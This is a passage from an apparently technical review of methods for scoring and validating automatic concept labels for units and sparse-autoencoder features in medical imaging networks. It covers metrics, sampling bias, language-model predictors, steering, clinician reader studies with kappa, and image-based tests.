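| F1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
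| AUC | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.995 |

The researchers ran both tests in eight settings, with networks for everyday objects, scenes, birds and text. They tested output units, hidden units and units trained to detect a given concept, along with simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for more than 90% of units on average.

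Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both tests. Recall did not drop for any unit in the extra-labels test, and it can't, because it is calculated only from images on which the unit is active. Precision dropped for only 46% of units in the missing-labels test, about what random variation would produce. AUC did not detect labels that were too broad, and the difference in mean activation between images with and without the concept did not detect labels that were too narrow. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, failed both tests. WPMI, a relative of the score that CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels, was borderline because its result depended on its settings.

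Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose a share γ of the images show the concept and the unit matches it perfectly. Removing half the labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. For a finding on one film in 10,000, these changes are too small to notice. But F1 falls by a third in both tests, however rare the concept is. More scores passed on the bird images, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the pictures.

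F1 and IoU did worse on the output units of a scene classifier than their averages suggest. In the missing-labels test, they dropped for only 57% of those units, while correlation dropped for at least 97% of units in every setting. Random damage may seem unlike the mistakes that labelling methods make, so the researchers repeated the tests on object classes, using real broader and narrower categories from a dictionary. The same five scores passed.

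### Why the choice of test images can hide the error

Recall is popular partly because it takes little work to measure, since people only have to look at the images that activate the unit. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimates that the top 100 images that CLIP-Dissect relies on account for only about 1.5% of a unit's total impact.

A common compromise is to take half the test images from those that activate the unit most and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each. Correlation had passed easily on evenly sampled images, but with this mix it failed the extra-labels test because its score dropped for only 60% of units.

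For example, if the drain unit is tested on its 100 active films and 100 random inactive ones, about 90 of the active films show a pneumothorax, but only about two of the inactive ones do. The precision of the label "pneumothorax" rises from 0.30 to 0.98, its F1 from 0.45 to 0.94 and its correlation from 0.51 to 0.88. Although the unit and the label are the same, the scores rise because the sample leaves out almost all the untreated patients.

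Researchers can oversample active images if they correct for it. Each inactive film in this sample stands for 99 films in the hospital, so the two inactive films with a pneumothorax stand for 198, and the corrected precision is 0.31. This estimate is very sensitive to the number of such films in the sample. It would be 0.48 with one and 0.23 with three.

It is therefore worth looking for images that don't activate the unit but may contain the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) choose images using both the unit's activation and a vision-language model's estimate of whether the concept is present, then correct for each image's chance of selection. This required about a thirtieth as many images as sampling evenly. The reduction matters because having three crowd workers mark every image would cost around $600 per label.

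The crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. With that error rate, one person marking drains on the hospital's 10,000 films would mark 87 of the 100 real drains and 1,287 films without one. The correct label "chest drain" would then get an F1 of only 0.12. Radiologists should do much better, but even a 1% error rate would limit the correct label to about 0.66. A low score can therefore result from a wrong label or from wrong marks. Combining several raters' answers reduces the errors in the marks.

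### Ranking the scores on units of known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct label is known, most of them output units. They paired every unit with every candidate label and checked how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A result of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.

Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored 0.67. Correlation scored only 0.66 when it was computed on a mixture of top and random images, so a good formula can still do poorly if the images are badly chosen. In one setup, where the candidates included broad categories as well as single classes, recall scored 0.08 and correlation scored 0.94.

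Cosine similarity ranks high, but it is sensitive to a constant shift in the activations. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, its cosine similarity score fell from around 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other scores stayed the same. The shift has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first.

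For rare findings, correlation therefore looks like the best single score. Recall is worth reporting too, because it shows how many patients with the finding the unit misses.

### What a high score does not prove

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Their ranking also depends mostly on output units, and hidden units may behave differently.

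A score is only as reliable as its concept vector. In the setup with broad categories, which used everyday images, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when the concept vector came from a vision-language model instead of the true classes. The drop could be larger for medical images, where such models are often weaker.

The score also depends on the patients. Suppose a second hospital has 10,000 films with 300 pneumothoraces, but 240 of those patients have drains, and there are 250 drains in total. The label "pneumothorax" gets an F1 of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.87 there, compared with 0.45 and 0.51 for the same unit in the first hospital. Both pairs of figures correctly measure how well the label fits the unit on one population, so a developer who tested only in the second hospital would have little reason to doubt the label.

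*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats choosing a label as the reverse of training a classifier and derives limits on how far a label's score on the probing dataset can differ from its score on new data. It also resamples the data to produce a set of plausible labels instead of one. Such guarantees usually assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones, so they would not cover a move from the second hospital to the first.

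All of these scores address the activation claim and leave the use claim open.

### Language models as the predictor

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many for people to check. Researchers therefore often give a label to a language model and ask it to predict which new examples activate the feature. Bills and colleagues proposed this test for neurons in 2023, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes it as standard. The samples can be very small. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the language model sees four active and four inactive texts for each feature.

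Bouzid and colleagues applied the method to MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model. It can take in up to three images, along with text such as the reason for the examination and an earlier report. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, which gave them 16,384 features. Each feature has an activation at every position in the model's input and output, including one position at the end of each image.

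For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 examples, half that strongly activated the feature and half that did not activate it, and wrote a short label describing the pattern. It then classified up to 200 new examples from other patients, one at a time, by whether the label applied. About half of these activated the feature, with activations in the top fifth. This produced labels and scores for 16,299 features.

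The researchers gave GPT-4o only text, with a placeholder word in place of each X-ray, because they doubted that general-purpose models could read such images reliably. They also tried adding the findings section of the report as a description of the image, but to their surprise this did not increase the number of interpretable features. They note that the text often already contained part of that description.

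Most of the labels predicted activation poorly. F1 was below 0.5 for 46% of the features and above 0.75 for only 1.8%. On a balanced set, a coin toss would score 0.5 and answering "active" every time would score 0.67, so a score of 0.5 or 0.6 is no evidence for a label. A network with random weights would be a more demanding comparison than either. The researchers also disclose a mistake in training the autoencoder that they think made its features slightly less interpretable.

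Recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that the labels were too general. Seventeen features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which had an F1 of 0.50. One feature was active on 99.3% of examples, and its label scored 0.40.

Some of the best labels were for devices and other specific findings. Surgical clips scored 0.96, and a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs) scored 0.97, though it was active on only 159 of 500,000 examples. Several features concerned chest tubes. One, whose label mentioned both removing a tube and checking for a pneumothorax afterwards, scored 0.86. GPT-4o worked only from text, so these scores show that the features follow the reports' descriptions of tubes, but not that they respond to a tube in the image.

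Two other features show how a label can score well and still be wrong. They were labelled as responding to image tags in double square brackets, and the labels scored 0.91 and 0.88. But MAIRA-2 never received those brackets. The researchers had added them to show GPT-4o which position each activation belonged to. The features were probably active at the end of an image, where GPT-4o always saw the placeholder in brackets. The same brackets appeared in the test, so the labels predicted well, but they don't identify what in the X-ray, if anything, activates the features.

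The balanced test set is another reason for caution. The false label "pneumothorax" would score 0.94 on such a set, while only 61 of MAIRA-2's features scored above 0.85. Tian and colleagues found a similar weakness in a general language model. They generated new texts resembling those that activate a feature and checked whether these also activated it, which is close to measuring precision. Of 1,347 features with prediction scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since people rated 79% of a sample that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

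Showing the images to the predictor removes one of these problems. In the MedCLIP study by Renzulli and colleagues, MedGemma received the X-rays both when it named the features and when it tested the names. For the features, 21 distinct labels had an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's original units. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was lower when the researchers shuffled the labels among the features, so the labels carry some information.

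Feature 283, one of the 21, closely resembles the drain example. Its label describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place", and its accuracy was 73%. MedGemma could have picked out the right films from the tubes alone, in which case the result doesn't support the pneumothorax part of the label. Using MedGemma to both write and test the labels is also circular, because it can repeat its naming mistakes in the test.

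### Predicting a feature and controlling the report

Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether their features could change MAIRA-2's reports in the way the labels suggest. They used steering, which adds a fixed amount of one feature to the model's internal state at every position while it writes. To give steering a good chance of working, they chose 67 features, mostly ones with an F1 above 0.85, plus some that were active more often. They steered the reports for 7,906 X-ray studies, and GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original, scoring changes to the labelled concept (on-target) and all other changes in content (off-target).

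Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the labelled concept alone. A feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) changed both the labelled concept and something else in 27.4% of reports. For some features, including those for rib fractures and scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), more than half the reports had off-target changes while the labelled concept hardly changed.

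The scoliosis label predicted its feature's activity well, with an F1 of 0.90. In one example, the original report described a normal chest. With the feature turned up, the report still did not mention scoliosis but described calcified lymph nodes, "known sarcoidosis" and wires from heart surgery.

Successful steering could be just as worrying. The feature with the 11.3% result represents clear lungs. In one case, the original report described a new opacity that might be pneumonia, and the steered report said the lungs were clear. GPT-4o gave the on-target change the maximum score and found no side effects.

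These results show that a label can predict when a feature is active even if adding the feature doesn't give control over the report, but they don't show that the network fails to use the feature. Adding the feature at every position is crude and may put the model into a state it would never reach otherwise. If the original report already describes the concept, an on-target change can't be seen. Some off-target changes may be exaggerated, because a short original such as "no significant change" differs in many ways from any fuller report. The judge was a language model rather than a radiologist.

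Bouzid and colleagues saw no strong link between a feature's prediction score and how well steering worked. They had chosen mostly high-scoring features, which would make a link hard to detect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of scores in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three general language models and compared each autoencoder's average prediction score with its success at steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. When they selected the features that most changed the model's choice of next word, steering improved considerably, but its correlation with the prediction scores fell to about zero.

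## Do clinicians see the labelled concept in the unit?

Clinicians can help test a label because they know what it means in practice and can mark what each image shows without knowing how active the unit was. Most studies have instead asked them to look at the images that activate a unit most and say what these have in common. Two early examples are mammography studies from 2018.

### Two mammography studies from 2018

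Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, trained four networks to decide whether a patch of a mammogram contained a malignant lesion. The training labels were only yes or no, so the networks had to learn any unit for calcifications or a type of mass without being given the concept's name. The researchers used Network Dissection to find the patches that activated each unit most and to highlight the active area, but had people name the units.

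Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist reviewed lists of 40 to 50 units in an online survey. The researchers had chosen some units because all or most of their top patches contained cancer, and chose the rest at random. For each unit, the experts answered the question "Do these images show recognizable phenomena?", described each phenomenon and said how it related to breast cancer. They could open the whole mammogram to see a patch in context.

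Wu, Peck and colleagues compared the annotations of 134 units with the BI-RADS reporting vocabulary and found a lot of overlap. Some units corresponded to masses with spiky edges, innumerable calcifications, architectural distortion or fatty breast tissue. One unit marked the pectoral muscle, which had no BI-RADS category. Some had no clear connection with cancer, and others mixed masses with calcifications. The comparison was qualitative, so the paper gives examples but doesn't count how many units matched a BI-RADS term.

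In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied one network that sorts patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many to annotate, so they ranked the units by influence, defined as a unit's highest activation on an image times the weight connecting the unit to the chosen class. For each class, they took the 20 units most often influential. These 60 units made up 59% to 76% of the eight most influential units per image, depending on the class.

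In a similar survey, a radiologist and a medical physicist annotated the 60 units, and one or both named a medical phenomenon in 45 of them. The researchers then explained each of the network's decisions by listing the names of the units that influenced it most. In one example, the network mistook a benign mass for a malignant one, and the most influential unit was named "calcified vessels", a benign finding.

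To check the explanations, Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared them with the radiologists' original reports. Their score is the average similarity between the words of the two texts, measured with word vectors learned from the contexts in which words occur. The name of the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and the names of the top eight scored 0.533. It is hard to say whether 0.627 is good without a score for names shuffled among the units. Both texts use the vocabulary of mammography, so even mismatched pairs should score well above zero. Such word vectors also tend to be similar for opposites that occur in similar sentences, such as "benign" and "malignant".

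Neither study has a baseline for how often readers would name a shared concept by chance. If a unit's top patches all contain cancer, a radiologist will see masses and calcifications in them, because that is what breast cancer looks like on a mammogram. The readers would probably also have found something in common among cancer patches chosen at random.

Agreement between the two experts is also unreported. The 45 units could be ones that both experts named, or 23 named by one and a different 22 named by the other. Where both named a unit, they may have given it different names. The three readers in the first study also co-wrote the paper, so they had some incentive to find units that made sense.

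These were reasonable choices for exploratory work, and the two studies showed that experts recognise concepts in many units of a network trained only on coarse labels. But the experts wrote the names themselves, so we can't infer from their annotations whether clinicians would agree with an automatic label.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two radiologists each judge whether 60 automatic labels fit their units. Each accepts 48 labels and rejects 12, with the following overlap.

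| | Reader B accepts | Reader B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A accepts | 42 | 6 |
| Reader A rejects | 6 | 6 |

The two readers agree on 48 of the 60 labels, or 80%. Two readers who each accept 80% of labels would agree on 68% by chance, even if they never looked at the images, because they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the labels and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

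$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These readers achieved a little over a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n(1-P_e)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{60 \times 0.32^2}} \approx 0.16$$

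so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.69.

Kappa depends on how often the readers accept a label. If each had accepted 30 labels instead of 48 and they had still agreed on 48 of the 60, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If both had accepted all 60 labels, raw agreement would be 100% but kappa would be undefined, since the formula divides zero by zero. That result would not show whether either reader could recognise a bad label, so a study needs to include some labels that readers ought to reject.

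### How much do readers differ?

Clinicians disagree about what images show even when no neural network is involved. Wu, Zhou and colleagues cite detection rates from 0.745 to 0.923 for radiologists reading mammograms. Those rates are for finding an abnormality at all, and agreement on the finer BI-RADS terms may well be lower. In prostate pathology, *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) notes that experts often disagree near the boundary between adjacent grades, including on whether glands are cribriform (pierced by many small holes).

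Ordinary anatomy can also be hard to label. For *SAGE* (2026), a collection of endoscopy images of the gut, three medical experts independently annotated 100 images. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.512 for the anatomical landmark and 0.531 for the section of the gut. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two readers.

Agreement can be low even when the readers are skilled. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025) reports kappas of 0.42 to 0.62 for dentists separating real dental X-rays from generated ones. It explains that if many of the images contain little useful information, even skilled readers' answers come close to independent guesses. Similarly, two good radiologists may disagree about a unit because its images have nothing clear in common.

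Disagreement between readers also limits how well a correct label can score. Suppose two equally accurate readers mark a finding on the same films with a kappa of 0.5, and that they mark it equally often and make their errors independently. If each reader's marks have a correlation of *r* with the truth, the two sets of marks have a correlation of *r*² with each other, which here equals kappa. So *r* is √0.5, or 0.71. A unit that followed the finding perfectly would correlate at only 0.71 with one reader's marks, and at 0.87 with the average of three such readers. Readers trained in the same way may also share errors, such as overlooking a thin rim of air at the top of the lung, and would then agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies.

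It is therefore sensible to judge an automatic label against how well two clinicians agree on the same task. *BrainTRACE* (2026) makes this comparison for a language model that judged AI systems' reasoning about brain tumour scans. Two neuroradiologists checked 60 reasoning steps for critical errors, without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Their kappa with each other was 0.767, although one of them had rescored the steps under a revised guideline, which may have raised it. Their kappas with the model were clearly lower, at 0.475 and 0.552, but could have passed for the usual disagreement among experts without the first figure for comparison. The model missed about half of the errors that each neuroradiologist flagged.

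### Recent studies with experts

Few studies have measured how well clinicians agree with automatic labels for units. Hossain, Bell and colleagues note in the abstract of *Histoscope* (2026) that few even test whether sparse autoencoder features in pathology align with expert judgement. Much of the recent work does involve experts, but usually to interpret features or to confirm that they make sense. For example, Zafeiriou and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues in which experts interpreted sparse features of tissue images so that the features could describe the tissue. Zafeiriou's team trained features to match pathologists' outlines, so those names had expert input from the start.

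In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network for images of single blood cells. They sampled 50 features from those with high average activation. A specialist in blood cells with about 15 years of experience then judged whether each feature represented a meaningful concept. They conclude that the features capture relevant properties of cells, but they don't report how many of the 50 the specialist accepted.

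They do give figures for a harder task involving two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They selected the 50 features most characteristic of each subtype compared with the other, and experts judged whether a specialist would recognise each feature as specific to the disease. The experts said yes for 32 of the 50 features in one subtype, but only 10 of the 50 in the other. The remaining 40 features in that second subtype still differed between the two groups of patients. The differences may reflect something real that specialists have no name for, variation in how the samples were stained, or chance, since the researchers picked the features from thousands of candidates. An expert who doesn't recognise a feature can't tell which.

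The evaluation of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting features of a pathology network, comes closer to testing automatic judgements. The tool classifies each feature as monosemantic (having one meaning) or polysemantic (having several) by how selectively it responds to diagnostic classes in images of the colon and rectum. Two pathologists then judged the features without seeing the tool's classifications. They agreed with the tool on all 50 features it had classified as monosemantic, but also judged 32 of the 38 it had classified as polysemantic to be monosemantic.

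The tool and the pathologists agreed on whether a feature was monosemantic for 56 of 88 features, with a kappa of only 0.18. The pathologists confirmed all 50 features that the tool called monosemantic, but this is limited evidence for the tool because they called 82 of the 88 monosemantic. The tool's verdict still carried some information, since the other six were all among the 38 it called polysemantic. Most of the disagreement arose because the tool counted diagnoses while the pathologists looked at the tissue, and a feature can follow one kind of tissue that occurs in several diagnoses. Neither verdict tests whether a feature's label is correct, because a feature can have a single meaning and still be mislabelled.

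Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, extracted about 10,000 features from a network for tissue images covering 32 types of cancer. They report that expert pathologists confirmed the features as recognisable and clinically meaningful. Working closely with the developers, as these pathologists did, is a good way to arrive at sensible names but a weak test of them. The team warns that the images that activate a feature most strongly are often not enough on their own in histology, where the differences that matter can be subtle. The pathologists therefore also saw generated images in which one feature became gradually stronger.

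There are two more direct checks of automatic names. One is the radiologist's review of unit 242 in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, which confirmed three of the unit's five concepts but covered only one unit and one reader. The other is in *DDxBasis* (2026), which studies a network for skin lesions. Its units are axes, or directions in the network's internal space, and each image has a position on each axis. A vision-language model called MONET names the two ends of each axis. The researchers compare the names with masks that show where dermatologists saw five structures on 2,590 lesions. Dermatologists can draw these masks without knowing an axis's name, or even that the axis exists, so the name can't influence what they draw.

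### What the top-activating images leave out

The drain unit from the earlier sections is active on 100 films, and 90 of them show a pneumothorax. Suppose a radiologist sees ten of these films, drawn at random, with the label "pneumothorax". On average, nine will show the disease, and about a third of the time all ten will. The radiologist therefore has good reason to accept the label. A second radiologist would probably accept it too, so their agreement would be high, and adding ten more readers would not reveal that the label is wrong.

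The readers see only films on which the unit is active, so their answers can measure precision but not recall. They never see the 210 films that show a collapsed lung without activating the unit. Good agreement between experts shows that they see the same thing in the films they are given, not that those films are representative.

Asking clinicians to name the unit before they see its label would help, because all ten films show a drain and an attentive reader might mention it. But their answers depend heavily on the question. In both mammography surveys, experts had to state how each phenomenon was related to breast cancer, which steers them towards disease. Experts can recognise features unrelated to disease if they know that these count as answers. In *ProtoMIL*, Sun and colleagues show pathologists named features so that the pathologists can find spurious ones, and one of the names is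 "blue ink".

Asking a clinician to rate an explanation's clinical relevance creates a different problem. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked a radiologist with over ten years of experience to score explanations for 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The explanations were of decisions on single images, not of units. Three methods that highlight parts of the image mostly scored 0, often because they marked clear areas of lung or places outside the lungs.

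The researchers treat this as a failure of the methods. It may well be, since the three methods also disagreed about which pixels mattered, so they can't all have been right. But a network can rely on something outside the lungs, and a faithful explanation of that network would also score 0. Rating unit labels by clinical relevance has the same problem, because it would favour "pneumothorax" over the true label.

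### Ratings from crowd workers

Crowd workers cost far less than radiologists, and researchers have used them to rate labels for thousands of units. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a network layer of 4,505 units to follow chosen concepts in everyday photographs. Workers saw the ten images that most activated each unit and rated on a five-point scale how well the unit's description matched them. Each unit received three ratings, at five cents each. For comparison, workers also rated CLIP-Dissect labels for 2,048 units of an ordinary network.

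Crowd workers gave the trained units an average rating of 3.91 and the ordinary ones 3.65. They agreed or strongly agreed with the description in 76.4% of ratings for trained units and 65.2% for ordinary ones. Four of the paper's authors then rated 100 units from each network without knowing which network a unit came from. They gave the trained units an average of 3.66 and the ordinary ones 3.30, while the crowd had given the same units 3.93 and 3.68. Both groups rated the trained network higher, but the authors gave lower scores and a wider gap between the two networks.

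Crowd ratings like these seem good enough for comparing two sets of labels, but much less suited to deciding whether one label is true. In the CLIP-Dissect study, labels picked at random got 2.61 out of 5, so an average of 3.65 on a similar scale is closer to random than it looks. Workers also make mistakes when they mark single photographs; later work by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found a 13% error rate. Combining their answers can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Most people can't see a small pneumothorax, so a large crowd could agree that a chest film shows a drain and still be unable to say whether the lung has collapsed.

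The images were also the top ten for each unit, so these ratings have the same blind spot as the expert studies.

### A protocol for a blinded reader study

A better study would use at least three clinicians who are not authors and don't know which network or labelling method they are testing. Blind review is feasible, since Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, had six pathologists review computer-edited tissue images blind. The researchers should choose the units before anyone looks at the units' images. They could choose some at random and some by influence, as in *DeepMiner*. They should report the two groups separately and include the units that nobody can name.

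Each unit then needs a set of images on which its activation varies. For the drain unit, 40 films could be enough to reveal the error.

| Films | Number | With a drain | With a pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit strongly active | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Unit weakly active | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Unit inactive, pneumothorax in the report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit inactive, no pneumothorax in the report | 10 | 0 | 0 |

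The weakly active films are included because a label can fit the strongest activations but fail at weaker ones, as the CLIP-Dissect labels often did. The third row contains films from untreated patients, which researchers have to look for deliberately, for instance by searching the written reports.

Readers first see the active and inactive films side by side, without a label, and write down what separates the two groups. The form should list devices, pen marks, patient position, image quality and "nothing" as acceptable answers. For the drain unit, most readers should write something like "chest drain", since collapsed lungs appear in both groups. Another clinician, who knows neither the network nor the source of each name, can then judge whether the readers' names and the automatic label mean the same thing. This comparison would also reveal a mismatch in meaning, such as "emphysema" used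 for air under the skin.

Next, readers choose among several labels for the same films. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* automates this test by ranking a feature's own description against four from other features. Guessing would put the right one at rank 3 on average. The four decoys are drawn at random from other active features, so many are probably easy to rule out. Readers would easily pick "pneumothorax" over "enlarged heart" and "rib fracture" for the drain unit's films, for example. The decoys should therefore include a broader term than the label, a narrower one, and things that often occur with the labelled concept. Readers also need a "none of these" option so that they don't have to choose a label when all of them are wrong.

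Some panels should contain random films from the same kinds of patients, not linked to any unit, so that the researchers can count how often readers still name a common concept. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to include such a baseline in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. They explained the decisions of pathology networks using a list of tissue concepts and checked whether the explanations recovered known features of the disease. Explanations spread over all the concepts did no better than a random baseline, while a version that used only a few concepts recovered much of what was known. Without the baseline, the first version might have looked moderately successful.

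Finally, readers mark findings on one film at a time, in random order, without seeing activations or labels. In the panel above, readers who made no errors would mark a pneumothorax on 28 films, and the unit is active on 18 of these. They would mark a drain on 20 films, and the unit is active on all of them. After correcting for how the films were chosen, these marks can be used to calculate recall, precision and correlation. Some films should appear twice to measure how consistent each reader is.

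This last step takes the most work. With 60 units, 40 films per unit and three readers, it requires 7,200 readings. A design that takes less work is to have the readers mark one large pool of films for a fixed list of findings and devices, then test every unit against those marks, much as *DDxBasis* does with its skin lesions. The pool has to contain enough examples of rare combinations, such as a collapsed lung without a drain, and the list has to include the true concept. If the list omits "chest drain", the marks can show that "pneumothorax" is a poor label for a unit that responds to drains, but they can't identify the right label.

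## Does the unit respond when the concept is added to an image or removed?

Activation statistics can show whether a unit responds to a collapsed lung or to the drain used to treat it, but only if the archive has enough films with one and not the other. Editing an image removes the need for such films. If someone erases the drain from a film and leaves everything else unchanged, any change in the unit's activation must come from removing the drain.

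Editing tools are not yet that precise, so researchers also use cheaper approximations. The cheapest needs no editing at all.

### Matched real images

Two real images that are alike in most respects can serve as a rough before-and-after pair. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses such pairs to label units. It extends SemanticLens, a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

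SemanticLens starts from a unit's top-activating images, cropped to the parts that matter to the unit. As in CLIP-Dissect, a vision-language model turns each image *x* and each phrase *t* into a list of numbers, or embedding, written φ(*x*) and φ(*t*). The method averages the embeddings of the *m* images and compares the average with each phrase:

$$\vartheta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x_j^+) \qquad \text{score}(t) = \cos(\vartheta, \phi(t)) - \cos(\vartheta, \phi(\varnothing))$$

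Here cos is cosine similarity and ∅ is an empty phrase. The unit gets the phrase with the highest score. The second term is the same for every phrase, so it affects only whether the unit gets a label at all. For the drain unit, the average mixes drains with collapsed lungs, because most of the top films show both.

Contrastive Semantic Projection gives each top image a partner. Among the images on which the unit's activation is below its own average, the partner is the one whose embedding is most similar to that of the top image. The method then subtracts what the two share:

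$$v_j = \phi(x_j^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x_j^+), \phi(x_j^-)\rangle\,\phi(x_j^-)$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two embeddings are similar. γ sets how much of the shared part to subtract, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The method adds up the results, weighted by activation, and compares the sum with each phrase as before. In one test on everyday photographs, nearly all of a unit's top images showed a spider in a web, and other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". The partners showed spiders and insects without webs, so the subtraction left "spider web", which fitted the unit's behaviour much better.

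The researchers also tested the method on 64 sparse autoencoder features from a network for melanoma, a skin cancer. GPT 5.2 wrote candidate labels from either the top images alone or the top images and their partners. For one feature, several methods selected "trichoscopic close-up", meaning a magnified photograph of hair and scalp. That label fit the top images and their partners equally well, so it couldn't explain why the feature was active only on the top images. Contrastive Semantic Projection selected "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

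The researchers scored the labels by using a separate dermatology vision-language model to estimate how well each label fitted each image, then correlating these estimates with the activations. The table gives the average correlation.

| Method | Diagnoses as the only candidates | Plus labels written from top images | Plus labels written from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
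| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| Contrastive, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| Contrastive, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

Showing GPT 5.2 the partners helped every method, although CLIP-Dissect barely gained. The evidence for the subtraction itself is weaker, because its best result beats CLIP-Dissect by 0.024 and each of those two averages has a standard error of about 0.022. All the correlations are low, which could be due to poor labels, a poor judge or features with no simple description.

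Full subtraction (γ = 1) did badly here because skin images look so alike, with an average similarity of 0.96 between the two sets. At that similarity, full subtraction shrinks an embedding of length 1 to 0.28, which removes much of the useful information too, while γ = 0.5 leaves 0.56. Something similar happened with photographs, where the subtraction removed everything that elephants share with other animals, and a unit for elephants got the label "elephant tree", a plant. Chest X-rays also look very alike, so I expect the same difficulty there.

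Whether matching exposes the drain unit depends on which films are paired. If a film showing a drain and a collapsed lung is paired with a film of an untreated collapsed lung, the subtraction leaves the drain. If it is paired with a film of a healthy patient of similar build, the subtraction leaves both the drain and the collapsed lung. A hospital could do better by pairing films of the same patient taken just before and just after a drain is removed. The lung is normally expanded in both, so the drain is the main difference, though the patient may also have moved or had other tubes removed in between.

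### Generated images of the labelled concept

Researchers can use an image generator to make pictures of a concept instead of searching for existing ones. *CoSy*, a benchmark for labels of units in networks for everyday images, prompts a generator with the label and compares the unit's activations on the resulting pictures with its activations on a control set of real photographs. One score is the AUC for telling the generated pictures from the controls by the unit's activation. The other is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation on the controls.

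In a check of the benchmark on 50 output units in each of four networks, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. Results for hidden units are harder to interpret, because a low score can come from poor generated images rather than a wrong label. One labelling method scored close to chance, but it often produced labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw.

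*Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds a third score, Diffusion Mean Activation. For *M* generated images *g*, it is

$$\text{DMA} = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a(g_i)}{\max_x a(x)}$$

where *a* is the unit's activation and the maximum runs over the probing dataset. A score of 1 would mean that the average generated picture activates the unit as much as its best real image does. With the same list of candidate labels for every method, the contrastive labels scored 0.34 for the channels of one network, against 0.31 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.28 for SemanticLens. For one set of sparse autoencoder features, the scores were 0.57, 0.53 and 0.50.

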